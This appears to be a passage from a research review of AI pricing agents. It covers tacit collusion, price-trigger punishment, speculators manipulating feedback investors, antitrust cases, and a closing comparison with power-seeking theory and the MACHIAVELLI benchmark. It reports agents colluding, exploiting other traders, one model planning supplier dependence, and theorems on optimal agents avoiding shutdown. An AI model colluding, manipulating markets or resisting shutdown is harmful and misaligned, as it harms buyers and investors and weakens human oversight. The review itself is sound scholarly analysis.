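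The records don't show which stations used the software, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary with the same title, list four signs:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how fast it reacted to competitors' price changes
- how strongly its prices responded to crude oil shocks
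- how strongly they responded to local weather

For each station, the researchers found the week with the sharpest break in each sign of adoption. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software reached the market.

Stations that adopted the software tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, and their managers may have differed in ways the data don't capture. The researchers therefore needed an instrument, a variable that makes a station more likely to adopt but doesn't otherwise affect its margin. They used the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can subsidise software and train staff, and it is unlikely to base that decision on conditions at one station.

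The result depends heavily on the instrument. Without it, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found almost no effect of adoption on margins in a working paper on the same data. The instrument would give misleading estimates if brands also changed something else about their pricing when they promoted the software. But the researchers found similar, somewhat larger effects when they instead used local broadband quality, which headquarters don't control.

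With the brand instrument, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. The increase came only from stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov estimate that increase at almost 40% compared with markets where none did. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), MSI's announcement of a later talk by Ershov, gives the increase as 30%.

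The working paper has more detail on how precise these estimates are. Its figures differ somewhat from the final ones because it used three signs of adoption instead of four. The usual margin was about 8 cents per litre.

| Market (2021 working paper) | Change in margin, cents per litre | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Only station in its postcode, adopts | +0.3 | −0.7 to +1.3 |
| Station with competitors, adopts | +0.9 | +0.5 to +1.3 |
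| Two stations, one adopts | −0.8 | −2.4 to +0.8 |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 | +0.8 to +5.6 |

If the software were only better at predicting demand or tracking wholesale costs, it should also have helped stations without competitors. These figures show no clear gain for those stations, but the range is wide enough to include the 0.9 cents that other stations gained. The contrast between markets with one adopter and markets with two is more convincing, but both stations adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets, and the range for them runs from 10% to 66% of the usual margin. The gap between the 30% and 40% figures is small compared with that range.

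### Why margins rose late

In the two-station markets, margins didn't jump when the second station adopted. The working paper tracks three changes over time.

| Time since both stations adopted | Margin, cents per litre | Chance of matching a rival's price cut within 5 minutes | Days when the usually dearer station charged less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | +0.6 | +6 points | −3 points |
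| 7 to 12 months | +1.2 | +8 points | −6 points |
| More than 12 months | +3.9 | +23 points | −21 points |

Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as learning, because Q-learning sellers in simulations also take a very long time to reach high prices. If margins were high only because the software had not learned to compete, they should have been high from the start and then fallen as it improved. The stations also became more likely to follow a rival's price cuts but not its price increases. The researchers think the programs learned from each other that undercutting is unprofitable.

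The timing is less certain than the table suggests. The range for the last margin figure is 0.4 to 7.4 cents, so the data would also fit a steady rise that began immediately. The last undercutting figure, a fall of 21 points, can't be literally right, because in markets without adopters the usually more expensive station undercut its rival on only about 10% of days. Since the data end in December 2018, only markets where both stations had adopted by the end of 2017 contribute to the last row, and these early adopters may have differed from the rest.

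People could also have caused the delay. Owners may have needed months to trust the software and stop overriding it, or a supplier may have improved it in an update. Assad and colleagues point out that human cartels in vitamins and bread also took a long time to raise prices, so a slow rise isn't specific to algorithms.

The matching of price cuts may also have a simpler explanation. The method identified adopters partly by how fast they reacted to rivals, so it was bound to select some stations that had started to match more often. This selection wouldn't explain why they matched only cuts, but a programmer could write that rule in one line, without any learning.

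It is unclear which software the German stations used. Harrington (2024) writes that they widely adopted a program from the Danish company a2i Systems. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany, although a German trade magazine had advertised its product. The company's published description of its program does not mention exploration, and the program seems closer to one that predicts the results of each price from past data. Other suppliers reveal even less. The researchers also do not know whether competing stations bought the same program. If they did, the supplier could have coordinated their prices.

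Brown and MacKay (2023) show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that simple programs reacting automatically to rivals' prices can raise prices without collusion. Assad and colleagues tested one prediction of this theory in the German petrol market, that prices should rise when only one of two rivals has the faster technology. They found no such rise, so the theory doesn't seem to fit that market.

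The German study gives good evidence that software weakened competition where all the local stations used it, but much weaker evidence that the software learned to do this by itself. An AI safety report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), therefore goes too far in saying that the results "strongly suggest that the algorithms adapted their pricing strategies to collude". Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the petrol brands or software firms.

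### Whether people hand over their pricing

If margins rise only when every competitor adopts pricing software, the increase depends on whether managers choose to adopt it. Normann, Rulié and colleagues tested that choice with 300 people in laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam (*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, 2025).

Participants played in pairs as competing sellers with no costs. Each chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated buyers, willing to pay up to 4, bought from the cheaper seller or split equally if the prices matched. If both sellers charged 4, they earned 120 each, but if one cut its price to 3, it earned 180 and the other earned nothing. After each period the game had a 95% chance of continuing. Everyone played five games, with partners redrawn before each.

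One group of participants set their own prices. A second could hand all pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, and a third could ask the same algorithm for advice and override it. The algorithm was a Q-learner whose strategy was fixed after training. It followed win-stay, lose-shift: it charged a price of 4 until it was undercut, then charged 1, and returned to 4 once both sellers had charged 1. Undercutting it therefore earned 180 + 30 = 210 over two periods, compared with 240 for keeping to 4. Participants saw how profitable the algorithm had been in an earlier experiment and practised against it.

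People used the pricing algorithm more when they could override it. On average, 82% asked for its advice, while 53% handed over their pricing, and both shares fell with experience. In the first game, the option to hand over pricing raised the average market price (the lower of the two prices) to 3.16, compared with 2.52 among people with no algorithm. But by the last game, people without an algorithm had learned to cooperate and reached 3.12, compared with 2.72 where they could hand over pricing and 2.22 where they could take advice.

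Two algorithms facing each other always charged the monopoly price of 4. But when people could choose whether to delegate their pricing, only about a quarter of markets had two algorithms after the first game. About half had one algorithm and one person, and prices there were lower, even though the person could have kept them at 4 by charging 4. Prices were lowest where both people had turned the algorithm down, perhaps because people who wanted to undercut kept control of their pricing. People who took advice tended to follow recommendations to punish a rival, but often failed to return to the high price afterwards.

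Like the German study, the experiment found that one algorithm isn't enough to raise prices. It also suggests that simulations that assume both sellers use the same agent overstate the danger. But a petrol station may behave more like the group that handed over its pricing, since suppliers in Assad and colleagues' study advertised that most owners leave the software alone. The participants also had only a few games to learn to use the algorithm well, while a firm could use it for years.

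Many firms buy pricing software that doesn't learn. Normann and colleagues cite a survey by Calzolari and Hanspach in which only 27% of companies selling repricing software described their algorithms as self-learning.

### Why the law reaches shared software first

Competition law readily applies to software that carries out an agreement between people. In 2015, David Topkins pleaded guilty to using pricing algorithms to coordinate the prices of posters sold online. PYMNTS's *Between Efficiency and Illegality* describes this as the first criminal case on algorithmic pricing.

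Competition law is much harder to apply to agents that learn separately, because there may be no agreement. Clark and Ershov conclude that adopting pricing software unilaterally wouldn't break competition law in most countries.

When competitors share pricing software, a court has more evidence to consider, because each competitor has a contract with the same supplier and may send it confidential data. American lawyers call this arrangement a hub and spokes, with the supplier as the hub and the competitors as the spokes. To prove that it is automatically illegal, the plaintiffs must also show a "rim", which is an agreement among the competitors. They can do this with circumstantial evidence, but similar prices alone aren't enough. Courts also look for signs such as a motive to fix prices or conduct that would be against a firm's interests if it were acting alone.

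Guests of several Atlantic City casino-hotels brought a case of this kind against the hotels and their software supplier, Cendyn. They allege that each hotel sent its private prices and occupancy figures to Cendyn's Rainmaker program, which processed them along with competitors' data and recommended room rates. According to the complaint, clients charged the recommended rate 90% of the time. The guests also allege that the higher rates were a sharp change of policy, because the hotels had previously kept rooms cheap to attract gamblers.

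The trial court dismissed the case because it saw no rim, meaning no agreement among the hotels themselves. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the court read the complaint as not alleging that the hotels' data was pooled. On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, read the complaint differently and reversed the dismissal in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). It held that the allegations, if true, could support a finding that the hotels had conspired through the software, but it did not decide whether the allegations are true.

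In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar case against Cendyn and Las Vegas hotels. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the Third Circuit's decision as the first by a federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing go forward. The alleged pooling of confidential data is an important difference between the two cases, according to A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed*.

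Data sharing is also central to the litigation over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to owners of apartment buildings. Tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023, claiming that the software let owners coordinate on higher rents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that the US Justice Department's case targeted information sharing through the software.

The plaintiffs in RealPage and *Cornish-Adebiyi* allege that competitors coordinated through a common supplier, not that pricing agents learned to collude on their own. Victories for the plaintiffs would therefore do little to prevent collusion among separately trained agents. A rule against pooling private data wouldn't stop the sellers in the standard simulations from colluding either, because they see only public prices and their own results.

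Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could instead examine the pricing rules directly. A regulator could run a pricing program in a simulated market before a firm uses it, and flag the program if it responds to a rival's price cut with a trigger strategy. They argue that algorithms are easier to examine than people because their pricing rules are written in code. That is true of rules a programmer wrote, but a trained Q-table or language model contains no readable rule, so the regulator would have to infer one from its behaviour. The regulator would also have to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition. The size of the response could help, as it did in Tran and Yu's test of GPT-5.2.

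Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, proposed a different approach in 2018. If evidence emerged that algorithms were making markets more collusive, firms found to have broken competition law might have to prove that their algorithms hadn't contributed. The commission also suggested considering whether to hold liable the outside companies that supply the technical expertise.

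## Whether stronger optimisation produces more collusion

In another 2020 article, Calvano and colleagues wrote that more sophisticated learning "makes it more likely that AI systems will discover profit-enhancing collusive pricing rules". Lambin and colleagues quote this as an assumption behind much Q-learning research, but their own experiments suggest the opposite.

The evidence is mixed, partly because "stronger optimisation" can refer to four changes. An agent can put more weight on future profit, get more training or exploration, use a better learning algorithm, or run on a more capable language model. These changes don't all move prices in the same direction.

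### Patience

Patience has the most consistent effect on collusion. Q-learning sellers and GPT-5.2 both priced close to the competitive level when future profit had little or no weight. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, language models' prices rose steadily with the discount factor stated in the prompt.

But an agent's patience, set by its discount factor, is part of its goal rather than a measure of its skill. A perfect optimiser that values only current profit will charge the competitive price. These results are good evidence that some high prices depend on expected future profit, but they don't show that agents collude more as they get better at pursuing a fixed goal.

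### Training and exploration

More exploration has raised prices in some experiments and lowered them in others. Three Q-learning sellers colluded more when they explored for longer, and in the two-price market, more pairs ended up with real punishment strategies when exploration faded more slowly. Among sellers with no memory, more exploration usually lowered prices.

Lambin and colleagues explain the second pattern with two memoryless Q-learners that can each cooperate or compete. Harrington's two-price example shows how the argument works. Both sellers charge the high price and earn 4, but each still estimates that the low price earns 2, as it did when both charged it. A seller that tries the low price now earns 6, which raises its estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight on future profit, the estimate exceeds 4 after seven trials, and the seller switches to the low price.

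A seller that explores 1% of the time, choosing either price with equal probability, tries the low price about once every 200 periods, or seven times in about 1,400. But if its exploration rate starts at 1% and shrinks by a thousandth of its value every period, it can expect to try the low price only about five more times, however long it runs. It will probably go on charging the high price without learning that undercutting pays.

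Lambin and colleagues prove that, in a smoothed version of the learning process, learners with constant exploration and unlimited time don't end up cooperating. They also prove that learners may never learn to compete if exploration fades too quickly. The first result seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose sellers kept returning to high prices under constant exploration. The results probably differ because Lambin and colleagues also impose conditions on the learning rates, which may stop the estimates from rising and falling together.

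They then simulated Q-learners that chose quantities and remembered the previous period, so punishment was possible. The learners' exploration rate fell to 0.1%, 1% or 10% by the end of training, and the more they explored, the less they cooperated. That fits the theory but doesn't prove that the cooperation was a mistake. When two sellers each make 10% of their choices at random, at least one does so in 19% of periods. Sellers that punish departures would then often punish accidents, which would make even a genuine reward-punishment scheme hard to learn.

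### Better learning algorithms

Lambin and colleagues next replaced Q-learning with three other methods, and the apparent collusion disappeared. Q-learning estimates what each action is worth and picks the best, while these methods adjust the probability of each action directly. They were Reinforce, which had a memory; Exp3, which had none; and the most sophisticated, an actor-critic method in which one neural network chooses actions and another evaluates them.

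Exp3 keeps no memory of its rival's actions and so can't punish them, which means its result has little bearing on whether better optimisers learn to threaten each other. The other two results are more relevant, but Lambin and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the direct adjustment of probabilities rather than sophistication as such, and they limit their conclusion to the market they studied.

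Other experiments also link better learning to lower prices. PPO reached competitive prices against most opponents. When Bichler and colleagues paired learners that had enough information to calculate what every possible price would have earned, prices became competitive within 10,000 periods, far faster than with pairs that learned only from their own profits.

Lambin and colleagues modelled two managers who each choose either a simple pricing algorithm, Q-learning, or a more sophisticated actor-critic method. The actor-critic method consistently outperformed Q-learning, so a manager whose rival uses Q-learning has a reason to upgrade. If both upgrade, the market can become competitive and both may earn less than before. The researchers therefore suggest that firms' choice of overly simple algorithms might itself be a sign of tacit collusion between the managers.

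### Threats and mistakes in one market

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found collusion through threats and collusion through faulty learning in the same simulated market. Their agents are speculators trading a financial asset rather than sellers setting a price, but they face similar incentives.

In each period, the speculators learn a new asset's value and decide how much to buy or sell. Their orders move the price towards that value, which reduces the profit on every unit, so a cartel would trade cautiously on its information. The market also has noise traders, who place random orders, and "information-insensitive" investors, who ignore news about the asset and respond only to its price. A market maker sets the price, balancing accuracy against the cost of holding stock.

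Suppose an asset usually worth 1 turns out to be worth 2. In the main setting, each unit that the speculators buy raises the price by about 0.002. Solving the model for two speculators, with no noise, gives these outcomes:

| | Units bought by each | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 | 1.67 | 55.6 |
| Both follow the cartel plan | 125 | 1.50 | 62.5 |
| One departs from the plan | 188 and 125 | 1.63 | 70.3 and 46.9 |

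Dou and colleagues gave the speculators Q-tables. Each speculator saw the current asset's value and the previous asset's value and price, then chose from 15 order sizes. The discount factor was 0.95. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, each lasting until no speculator's strategy had changed for a million periods. Sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, which would be about six hours to 19 months at a thousand trades per second.

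With very little noise, the average profit gain was about 0.75, which meant the speculators earned about 10% more than they would have by competing. Even a perfect cartel of two would earn only 12.5% more.

The speculators' high profits seem to have depended on threats. When the researchers forced one speculator to trade more aggressively for a period, both traded aggressively in the next, and both lost money. Speculators can't see each other's orders, so they react to the price. An unexpected noise order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual order got no reaction on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off aggressive trading of about the same size. This is a price-trigger strategy, in which speculators trade cautiously until the price moves too far, then compete for a while. When the researchers removed the last price from the speculators' memory, the profit gain fell to zero.

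Some of the doubts about punishment by Q-learning sellers apply here too. Removing the last price also shrinks the Q-table, which makes learning easier. The noise orders all pushed the price in the same direction as aggressive trading would, whereas pricing agents also retaliated against price rises that helped them. Dou and colleagues report that no *local* departure was profitable. In the pricing market, however, single undercuts usually lost money, but a longer plan raised profit by 17.5% on average.

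Heavy noise also produced high profits, but without any threat of retaliation. When the researchers forced one speculator to trade aggressively, the other didn't react, and the first returned to its usual order.

The table helps explain why. Suppose noise traders buy or sell 100 units, a typical amount in the noisy setting. The price moves by 0.2, which changes the profit on a cautious order of 125 by 25 and on an aggressive order of 188 by about 38. The aggressive order's advantage is only 7.8, so one unlucky trade can easily make it look like the worse choice.

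Bad luck also has a more lasting effect on a Q-learning speculator than good luck. A large loss lowers the speculator's estimate of an aggressive order's value, so it stops placing that order and the estimate stays too low. After a large gain, it keeps placing the order, which corrects the estimate. Larger orders are more exposed to noise and therefore more likely to be dropped. Both speculators end up trading cautiously, and each profits from the other's error. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and they call collusion sustained by threats "artificial intelligence".

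| Market | How speculators collude | More noise | More patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many information-insensitive investors, little noise | Threats | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Many information-insensitive investors, heavy noise | Biased learning | More collusion | Almost no effect |
| Few information-insensitive investors, any noise level | Biased learning | More collusion | Almost no effect |

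The number of information-insensitive investors matters because they absorb the speculators' orders. When there are few of them, the market maker concentrates on pricing the asset accurately. The speculators must then trade cautiously to avoid giving away what they know, and noise obscures their orders. They can no longer tell from the price whether one of them has departed from the cautious plan, so the threat of punishment cannot deter anyone from doing so.

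Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling trading "collusion" when it involves no agreement or intent. The objection is strongest for the speculators that don't react to each other. Dou and colleagues accept that Calvano and colleagues might not count that case as collusion either, but point out that it does much the same damage to the market.

The effect of better optimisation depends on how the speculators collude. When Dou and colleagues let speculators remember more of the market's history, threat-based collusion became stronger and more profitable. Where collusion came from biased learning, an earlier version of the paper found that profits rose with the learning rate. A high learning rate makes an agent forget old experience sooner, so the worse learners colluded more in that market.

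In the earlier version, Dou and colleagues also argue that speculators are unlikely to upgrade from basic software, because one better algorithm could make the others unprofitable and start a race that leaves everyone with minimal profit. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Lambin and colleagues, where upgrading was profitable as long as the rival didn't upgrade. Firms would have to hold back because they expected their rivals to upgrade in response, which amounts to colluding over the choice of software.

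### Speculators that plan

Basic Q-learning agents react to past outcomes. In a second project, the same team gave its speculators the ability to plan by anticipating how today's trades will change the market they face later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that also contains positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has been rising. The business school's magazine, *Knowledge at Wharton*, covered the work in October 2026 in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*.

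The planning speculators learned to manipulate these investors. After good news, the speculators bought together and pushed the price above the asset's value. The feedback investors followed, and the speculators then sold at the inflated price. They did the reverse after bad news.

Inflating a bubble is harder to coordinate than cautious trading. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each speculator would like to sell before the others. If the bubble never grows large, the speculators also have little means of punishing anyone who didn't help inflate it. They still coordinated without communicating, by using a more elaborate set of price triggers. According to Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reactive Q-learners behaved differently in this market.

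This is the clearest case so far of a better algorithm producing more coordination. However, the coordination is of a different kind from that in the first study, and it depends on having feedback investors to exploit. Dou reports that the destabilising strategies emerge when feedback trading is strong. The result also comes from planners trading against other planners. A planner trading against a reactive learner might cooperate with it or exploit it.

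### More capable language models

Results for language models don't follow a simple trend. Replacing one of two 32-billion-parameter sellers with a 14-billion-parameter one barely changed the average price. Measured by high prices, GPT-5.2 colluded less than the much older GPT-4, and it made less profit from the same prompt. Measured by punishment, it colluded more than two smaller OpenAI models, which didn't punish price cuts as it did. Nobody has tested how GPT-4 responds to a forced price cut.

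Weak models can also charge high prices because they are bad at the task, as GPT-5 nano did when it priced far above the monopoly level. A better optimiser would have cut its prices, whether or not it tended to collude.

In the vending-machine simulations, which include more generations of models, cartels were less common with Opus 4.8, returned with Fable 5 and Opus 5, and disappeared with Opus 5.5. Capability is unlikely to have fallen enough to explain that last change, so a change in safety training is a more plausible cause. The instructions, the rivals and the number of emails the agents sent also varied.

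Another reason these simulations are a poor test of optimisation is that almost any recent model can write an email proposing a price. Whether a model does so depends more on its behavioural tendencies, and on whether it treats the email as allowed under the rules, than on how well it optimises.

*Ex Machina*, which studies mutual fund withdrawals rather than pricing, also provides evidence against assuming that better reasoning brings better coordination. Its AI investors decide when to withdraw from a fund, and each one's best choice depends on what the others do. Q-learning investors coordinated with each other but tended to withdraw too early. Language models came closer to what theory predicts but coordinated less well because they held different beliefs about the situation.

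### One better optimiser or several

Much of the disagreement comes from not distinguishing between one strong optimiser facing a partner whose strategy is fixed and several strong optimisers facing each other.

A better optimiser exploits whatever mistakes a fixed partner makes. It will undercut a partner that never reacts to undercutting, but a patient optimiser will not undercut one that follows a real trigger strategy. Improving one agent therefore breaks arrangements that lasted only because the agent had missed a profitable chance to undercut, while preserving those sustained by an effective threat of punishment. The arrangements between trained Q-learning sellers fell between these two cases.

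Real partners aren't fixed, and how quickly they adapt makes a large difference. Suppose a seller in the standard market cuts its price from 1.93 to 1.66, and its rival keeps charging 1.93 for k periods before both fall to the competitive price for good. With a discount factor δ, the cut pays if

0.412 × (1 − δᵏ) + 0.223 × δᵏ > 0.337

The left side is a weighted average of the profits before and after the rival responds, and the right side is the profit from keeping the monopoly price. The price cut is profitable only if the rival takes more than about 18 periods to respond at δ = 0.95, or more than about 92 at δ = 0.99.

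A Q-learner whose table contains no punishment for undercutting has to relearn its prices one entry at a time, so it can take many periods to respond to a rival's price cut. A language model that reads the recent price history can respond in the next period. Upgrading only one of two slow learners would therefore tend to destabilise high prices, because the upgraded seller can profit from undercutting for a long time before its rival responds. Upgrading both can remove that opportunity and make high prices more stable.

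A quick response deters undercutting only if the other seller anticipates it. Bichler and colleagues similarly distinguish standard learners, which respond to their accumulated profits, from language models, which may pass up a profitable undercut because they expect it to lower the rival's future prices. PPO maximises long-run reward, but an agent can value future rewards without predicting how its rival will react, which may be why PPO usually ended at competitive prices. The agents in *Beyond Human Intervention*, which learned to model each other, and the planning speculators are closer to the case in which several strong optimisers sustain collusion.

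Even then, collusion isn't guaranteed, because the sellers also need a way to reach a high price together. Most GPT-5.2 pairs never reached cartel-like prices, although the model punished price cuts. Better reasoning also works against a cartel in a market with a known last day, such as the vending-machine simulation.

The strongest theoretical claim that computing power favours collusion is in Maymin's *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP* (2026). In the paper's model, firms sell many products while demand shifts in ways they can't observe directly. To enforce a cartel, they have to work out whether the sales they see are consistent with everyone keeping the agreement. Maymin proves that this problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. On this view, competition survives because firms can't do the calculation, and AI will eventually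 let them do it.

NP-hardness concerns only the worst cases, so Maymin also assumes that in the markets that matter, no practical method detects cheating noticeably better than chance. That is a very strong assumption, because at a discount factor of 0.95, a cartel in the standard market could survive if its members caught only about 3.5% of undercuts and never punished by mistake. Maymin cites the Q-learning experiments as support, but those sellers could see each other's prices and worked from a table of 3,375 numbers, so a lack of computing power wasn't what had kept them from colluding.

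### Isolating capability

The cleanest test would use a single language model and vary how long it reasons before answering. Using the same weights would keep the safety training and the training data about cartels constant. The researchers would also hold the prompt, price history and run length constant, and give the agents no way to send messages.

The researchers would then run three pairings: two sellers with little reasoning, two with a lot, and one of each. Each pairing would need a version in which future profit doesn't count, and a test in which they force each seller in turn to cut its price. They could also measure how exploitable each seller is by training a separate program to earn as much as possible against it.

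| Pairing | If high prices are mistakes | If threats sustain high prices |
|---|---|---|
| Little reasoning, little reasoning | High, and easy to exploit | Lower or unstable |
| Little reasoning, much reasoning | Lower, with the stronger seller earning more | High only if the weaker seller also retaliates |
| Much reasoning, much reasoning | Close to competitive | High, but competitive when future profit doesn't count |

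Reasoning time is only one part of capability, so researchers should repeat the test with different sizes of one open model family. Keppo and colleagues' comparison of 32-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models comes closest, but it still needs a pair of 14-billion-parameter sellers. The test would also need more runs than most of these studies used. If a quarter of the weaker pairs and half of the stronger pairs formed cartels, they would need about 55 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

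## How far the comparison with power-seeking goes

The pricing experiments resemble what AI safety researchers fear, in which an agent with a harmless goal finds a harmful way to pursue it. The argument connecting the two runs as follows:

1. Owners gave pricing agents an ordinary goal, to maximise profit.
2. Nobody asked the agents to harm anyone.
3. The agents optimised for profit and found a harmful strategy, which was to keep prices high and retaliate against undercutting.
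4. Very different kinds of agent found this strategy.
5. More capable agents with ordinary goals may therefore find other harmful strategies, including power-seeking.

The conclusion is modest, since it only says that they may. What matters is how much more likely the pricing results make it.

### The case for the comparison

A common objection to worries about power-seeking is that they project human drives onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) mentions this objection as part of the debate it aims to clarify with mathematics. The pricing results weaken the objection, because harmful behaviour evidently doesn't require a harmful motive. A Q-learning seller is a table of 3,375 numbers with no greed and no representation of buyers, yet pairs of these sellers learned to charge prices that hurt buyers.

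Q-learning sellers, GPT-5.2 and the simulated speculators acquired their strategies in very different ways, but all of them reacted to departures from collusion in ways that made those departures costly. Researchers dispute whether the Q-learning sellers were really punishing anyone, but the shared pattern suggests that retaliation is useful because of how markets work, regardless of which program is trading. Instrumental convergence is a similar idea on a larger scale.

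The closest resemblance is that the expectation of retaliation gives a seller power over its rival. Suppose both charge the monopoly price in the standard market, with a discount factor of 0.95. If one seller never reacted, its rival could raise the value of its own profits from 6.74 to 8.24, a gain of 22%, by undercutting forever. If the seller would respond by charging the competitive price from then on, undercutting would instead lower the value of the rival's profits from 6.74 to 4.65, a loss of 31%.

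Influence over others is part of what safety researchers mean by power, but the seller's influence here is narrow. It covers only the rival's price, and the rival has the same influence over the seller. It also doesn't grow, since after 10,000 periods of high prices neither seller can do anything it couldn't do at the start. Claude Fable 5 came nearer to power-seeking in the vending-machine simulation when it planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies, because it could have used that control for other things too.

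### Weak points in the argument

Profit is an ordinary goal, but pursuing it can work against buyers. When Fish and colleagues screened language models as monopolists, they counted setting a high price as competence. An agent that charges high prices is following its instructions, and competition normally prevents it from doing so. In the later experiments, competition surprisingly failed to keep prices down, which is weaker evidence that the agents' goals went wrong than the argument suggests.

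Optimisation found the harmful strategy in only some of the experiments. Many sellers without memory reached high prices because they misjudged what other prices would earn, and better learning usually brought those prices down. These cases don't support the argument, since the fear about power-seeking is that agents will become good at getting what they want. The best support comes from agents whose prices fell when future profit stopped mattering, as with GPT-5.2 and the Q-learning sellers of Calvano and colleagues.

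The variety of agents also adds little support for instrumental convergence, which is a claim about agents with different goals. The pricing agents learned in different ways but had the same goal, profit, so their behaviour shows at most that different programs solve one problem in similar ways. Computing power helps with almost any goal, but high prices help with few besides profit. A seller told to serve as many customers as possible, for example, would charge the lowest price it could.

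In the standard market, the agent maximises profit itself and has nothing to spend it on. An agent that could spend its profit might set high prices as a means to something else, since money, like power, helps with almost any goal.

### Differences in the harm and in the agents

Collusion harms buyers because the agents' objectives leave them out. In the standard market, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises the two sellers' combined profit by about 0.23 per period and costs buyers about 0.39, by the usual measure for logit demand. If both agents' objectives gave buyers' losses 60% as much weight as profit, the monopoly price would no longer score higher on those objectives than the competitive price. Few owners would choose such an objective, but the calculation shows that the problem is a badly specified objective, at least from society's point of view.

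Correcting the objective might do much less to prevent power-seeking than to prevent collusion. If staying switched on helps with almost every goal, an agent with a better goal still has nearly as much reason to stay on.

Collusion also requires at least two sellers, and it often weakens when one of them is impatient or uses different software. By contrast, an agent could hoard computing power or evade its overseers on its own.

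A further difference is that a Q-learning seller has no plan. Trial and error can still produce behaviour that keeps an agent running, even if the agent never represents that as an aim. But the lack of a plan limits how far the behaviour carries over to new situations. Trained sellers lost most of their coordination when they met a new partner, while the agent that safety researchers worry about would find ways to keep its power in situations it had never encountered.

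### What the theorem on power says

Turner and colleagues gave the best-known mathematical argument for expecting power-seeking. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal agent acts to collect as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

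Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent cares about its average reward in the long run. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever and gets 0.5 on average. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, and the higher of two random numbers averages 2/3. With three states the average is 3/4, so an agent's power, measured this way, grows with the number of options it has.

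The main theorem is about where optimal agents end up. Suppose an agent can either shut down or keep running and settle in one of three other states. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6. In the other 18, an optimal agent avoids shutdown. With 99 other states, it would avoid shutdown in 99% of the arrangements.

The general proof uses the same idea. If one group of final outcomes contains a copy of another group, swapping the rewards turns any reward function that favours the smaller group into one that favours the larger. At least as many reward functions therefore favour the larger group as the smaller. Since a running agent can usually reach many more final outcomes than one that has shut down, Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown.

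The result covers only optimal behaviour in a finite world, and "most" reward functions means most rearrangements of a given set of rewards. Developers don't choose rewards at random from these rearrangements, so the count isn't a probability. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they don't yet formally understand when an agent seeking power would take it from other agents.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to agents that need not behave optimally but are "retargetable", meaning that changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect them to different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that trained agents should tend to seek power under most reward functions, to the extent that they actually optimise the reward they were trained on.

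The pricing results don't test any of this, because the standard market contains hardly any power to seek. A Q-learning seller can post any of its 15 prices in every period, whatever it did before. The pairs that Calvano and colleagues trained usually returned to their earlier prices, even after an undercut. A seller that can always return to its earlier position has not permanently lost any options. Turner and colleagues prove that two states have nearly equal power if a patient agent can move between them in one step. The same is true of states several steps apart if the agent is patient enough.

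A permanent trigger strategy would be an exception. A seller that kept its price high could still undercut later, but after undercutting it could never return to shared high prices. Keeping the price high would therefore preserve options in the sense that the theorem describes. However, the Q-learning sellers in the standard market didn't learn permanent punishments. The experiments also couldn't have shown what agents do under most goals, because every seller had the same goal.

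A proper test would give agents something worth acquiring, such as control of a rival's supplier or the ability to block their owner's off switch. Researchers would then give different agents different goals, such as profit, market share or the number of customers served. If the agents made the same acquisitions whatever their goal, that would be evidence of convergence.

### Direct tests of power-seeking

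The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023) was an early attempt to measure whether agents trained for reward seek power. In its 134 text games, the player picks from written options. Annotations record how these choices affect the player's physical power, money, social influence and influence over other characters' well-being.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, ran the benchmark's agents on ten of the games. They trained a Q-learning agent to maximise points in each game and compared it with a random player, whose scores for power and ethical violations they set to 100.

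| Agent | Share of available points | Power | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 30% | 164 | 162 |
| Trained for points with an "artificial conscience" | 28% | 106 | 106 |
| Language model (Llama 2 7B) | 13% | 101 | 104 |

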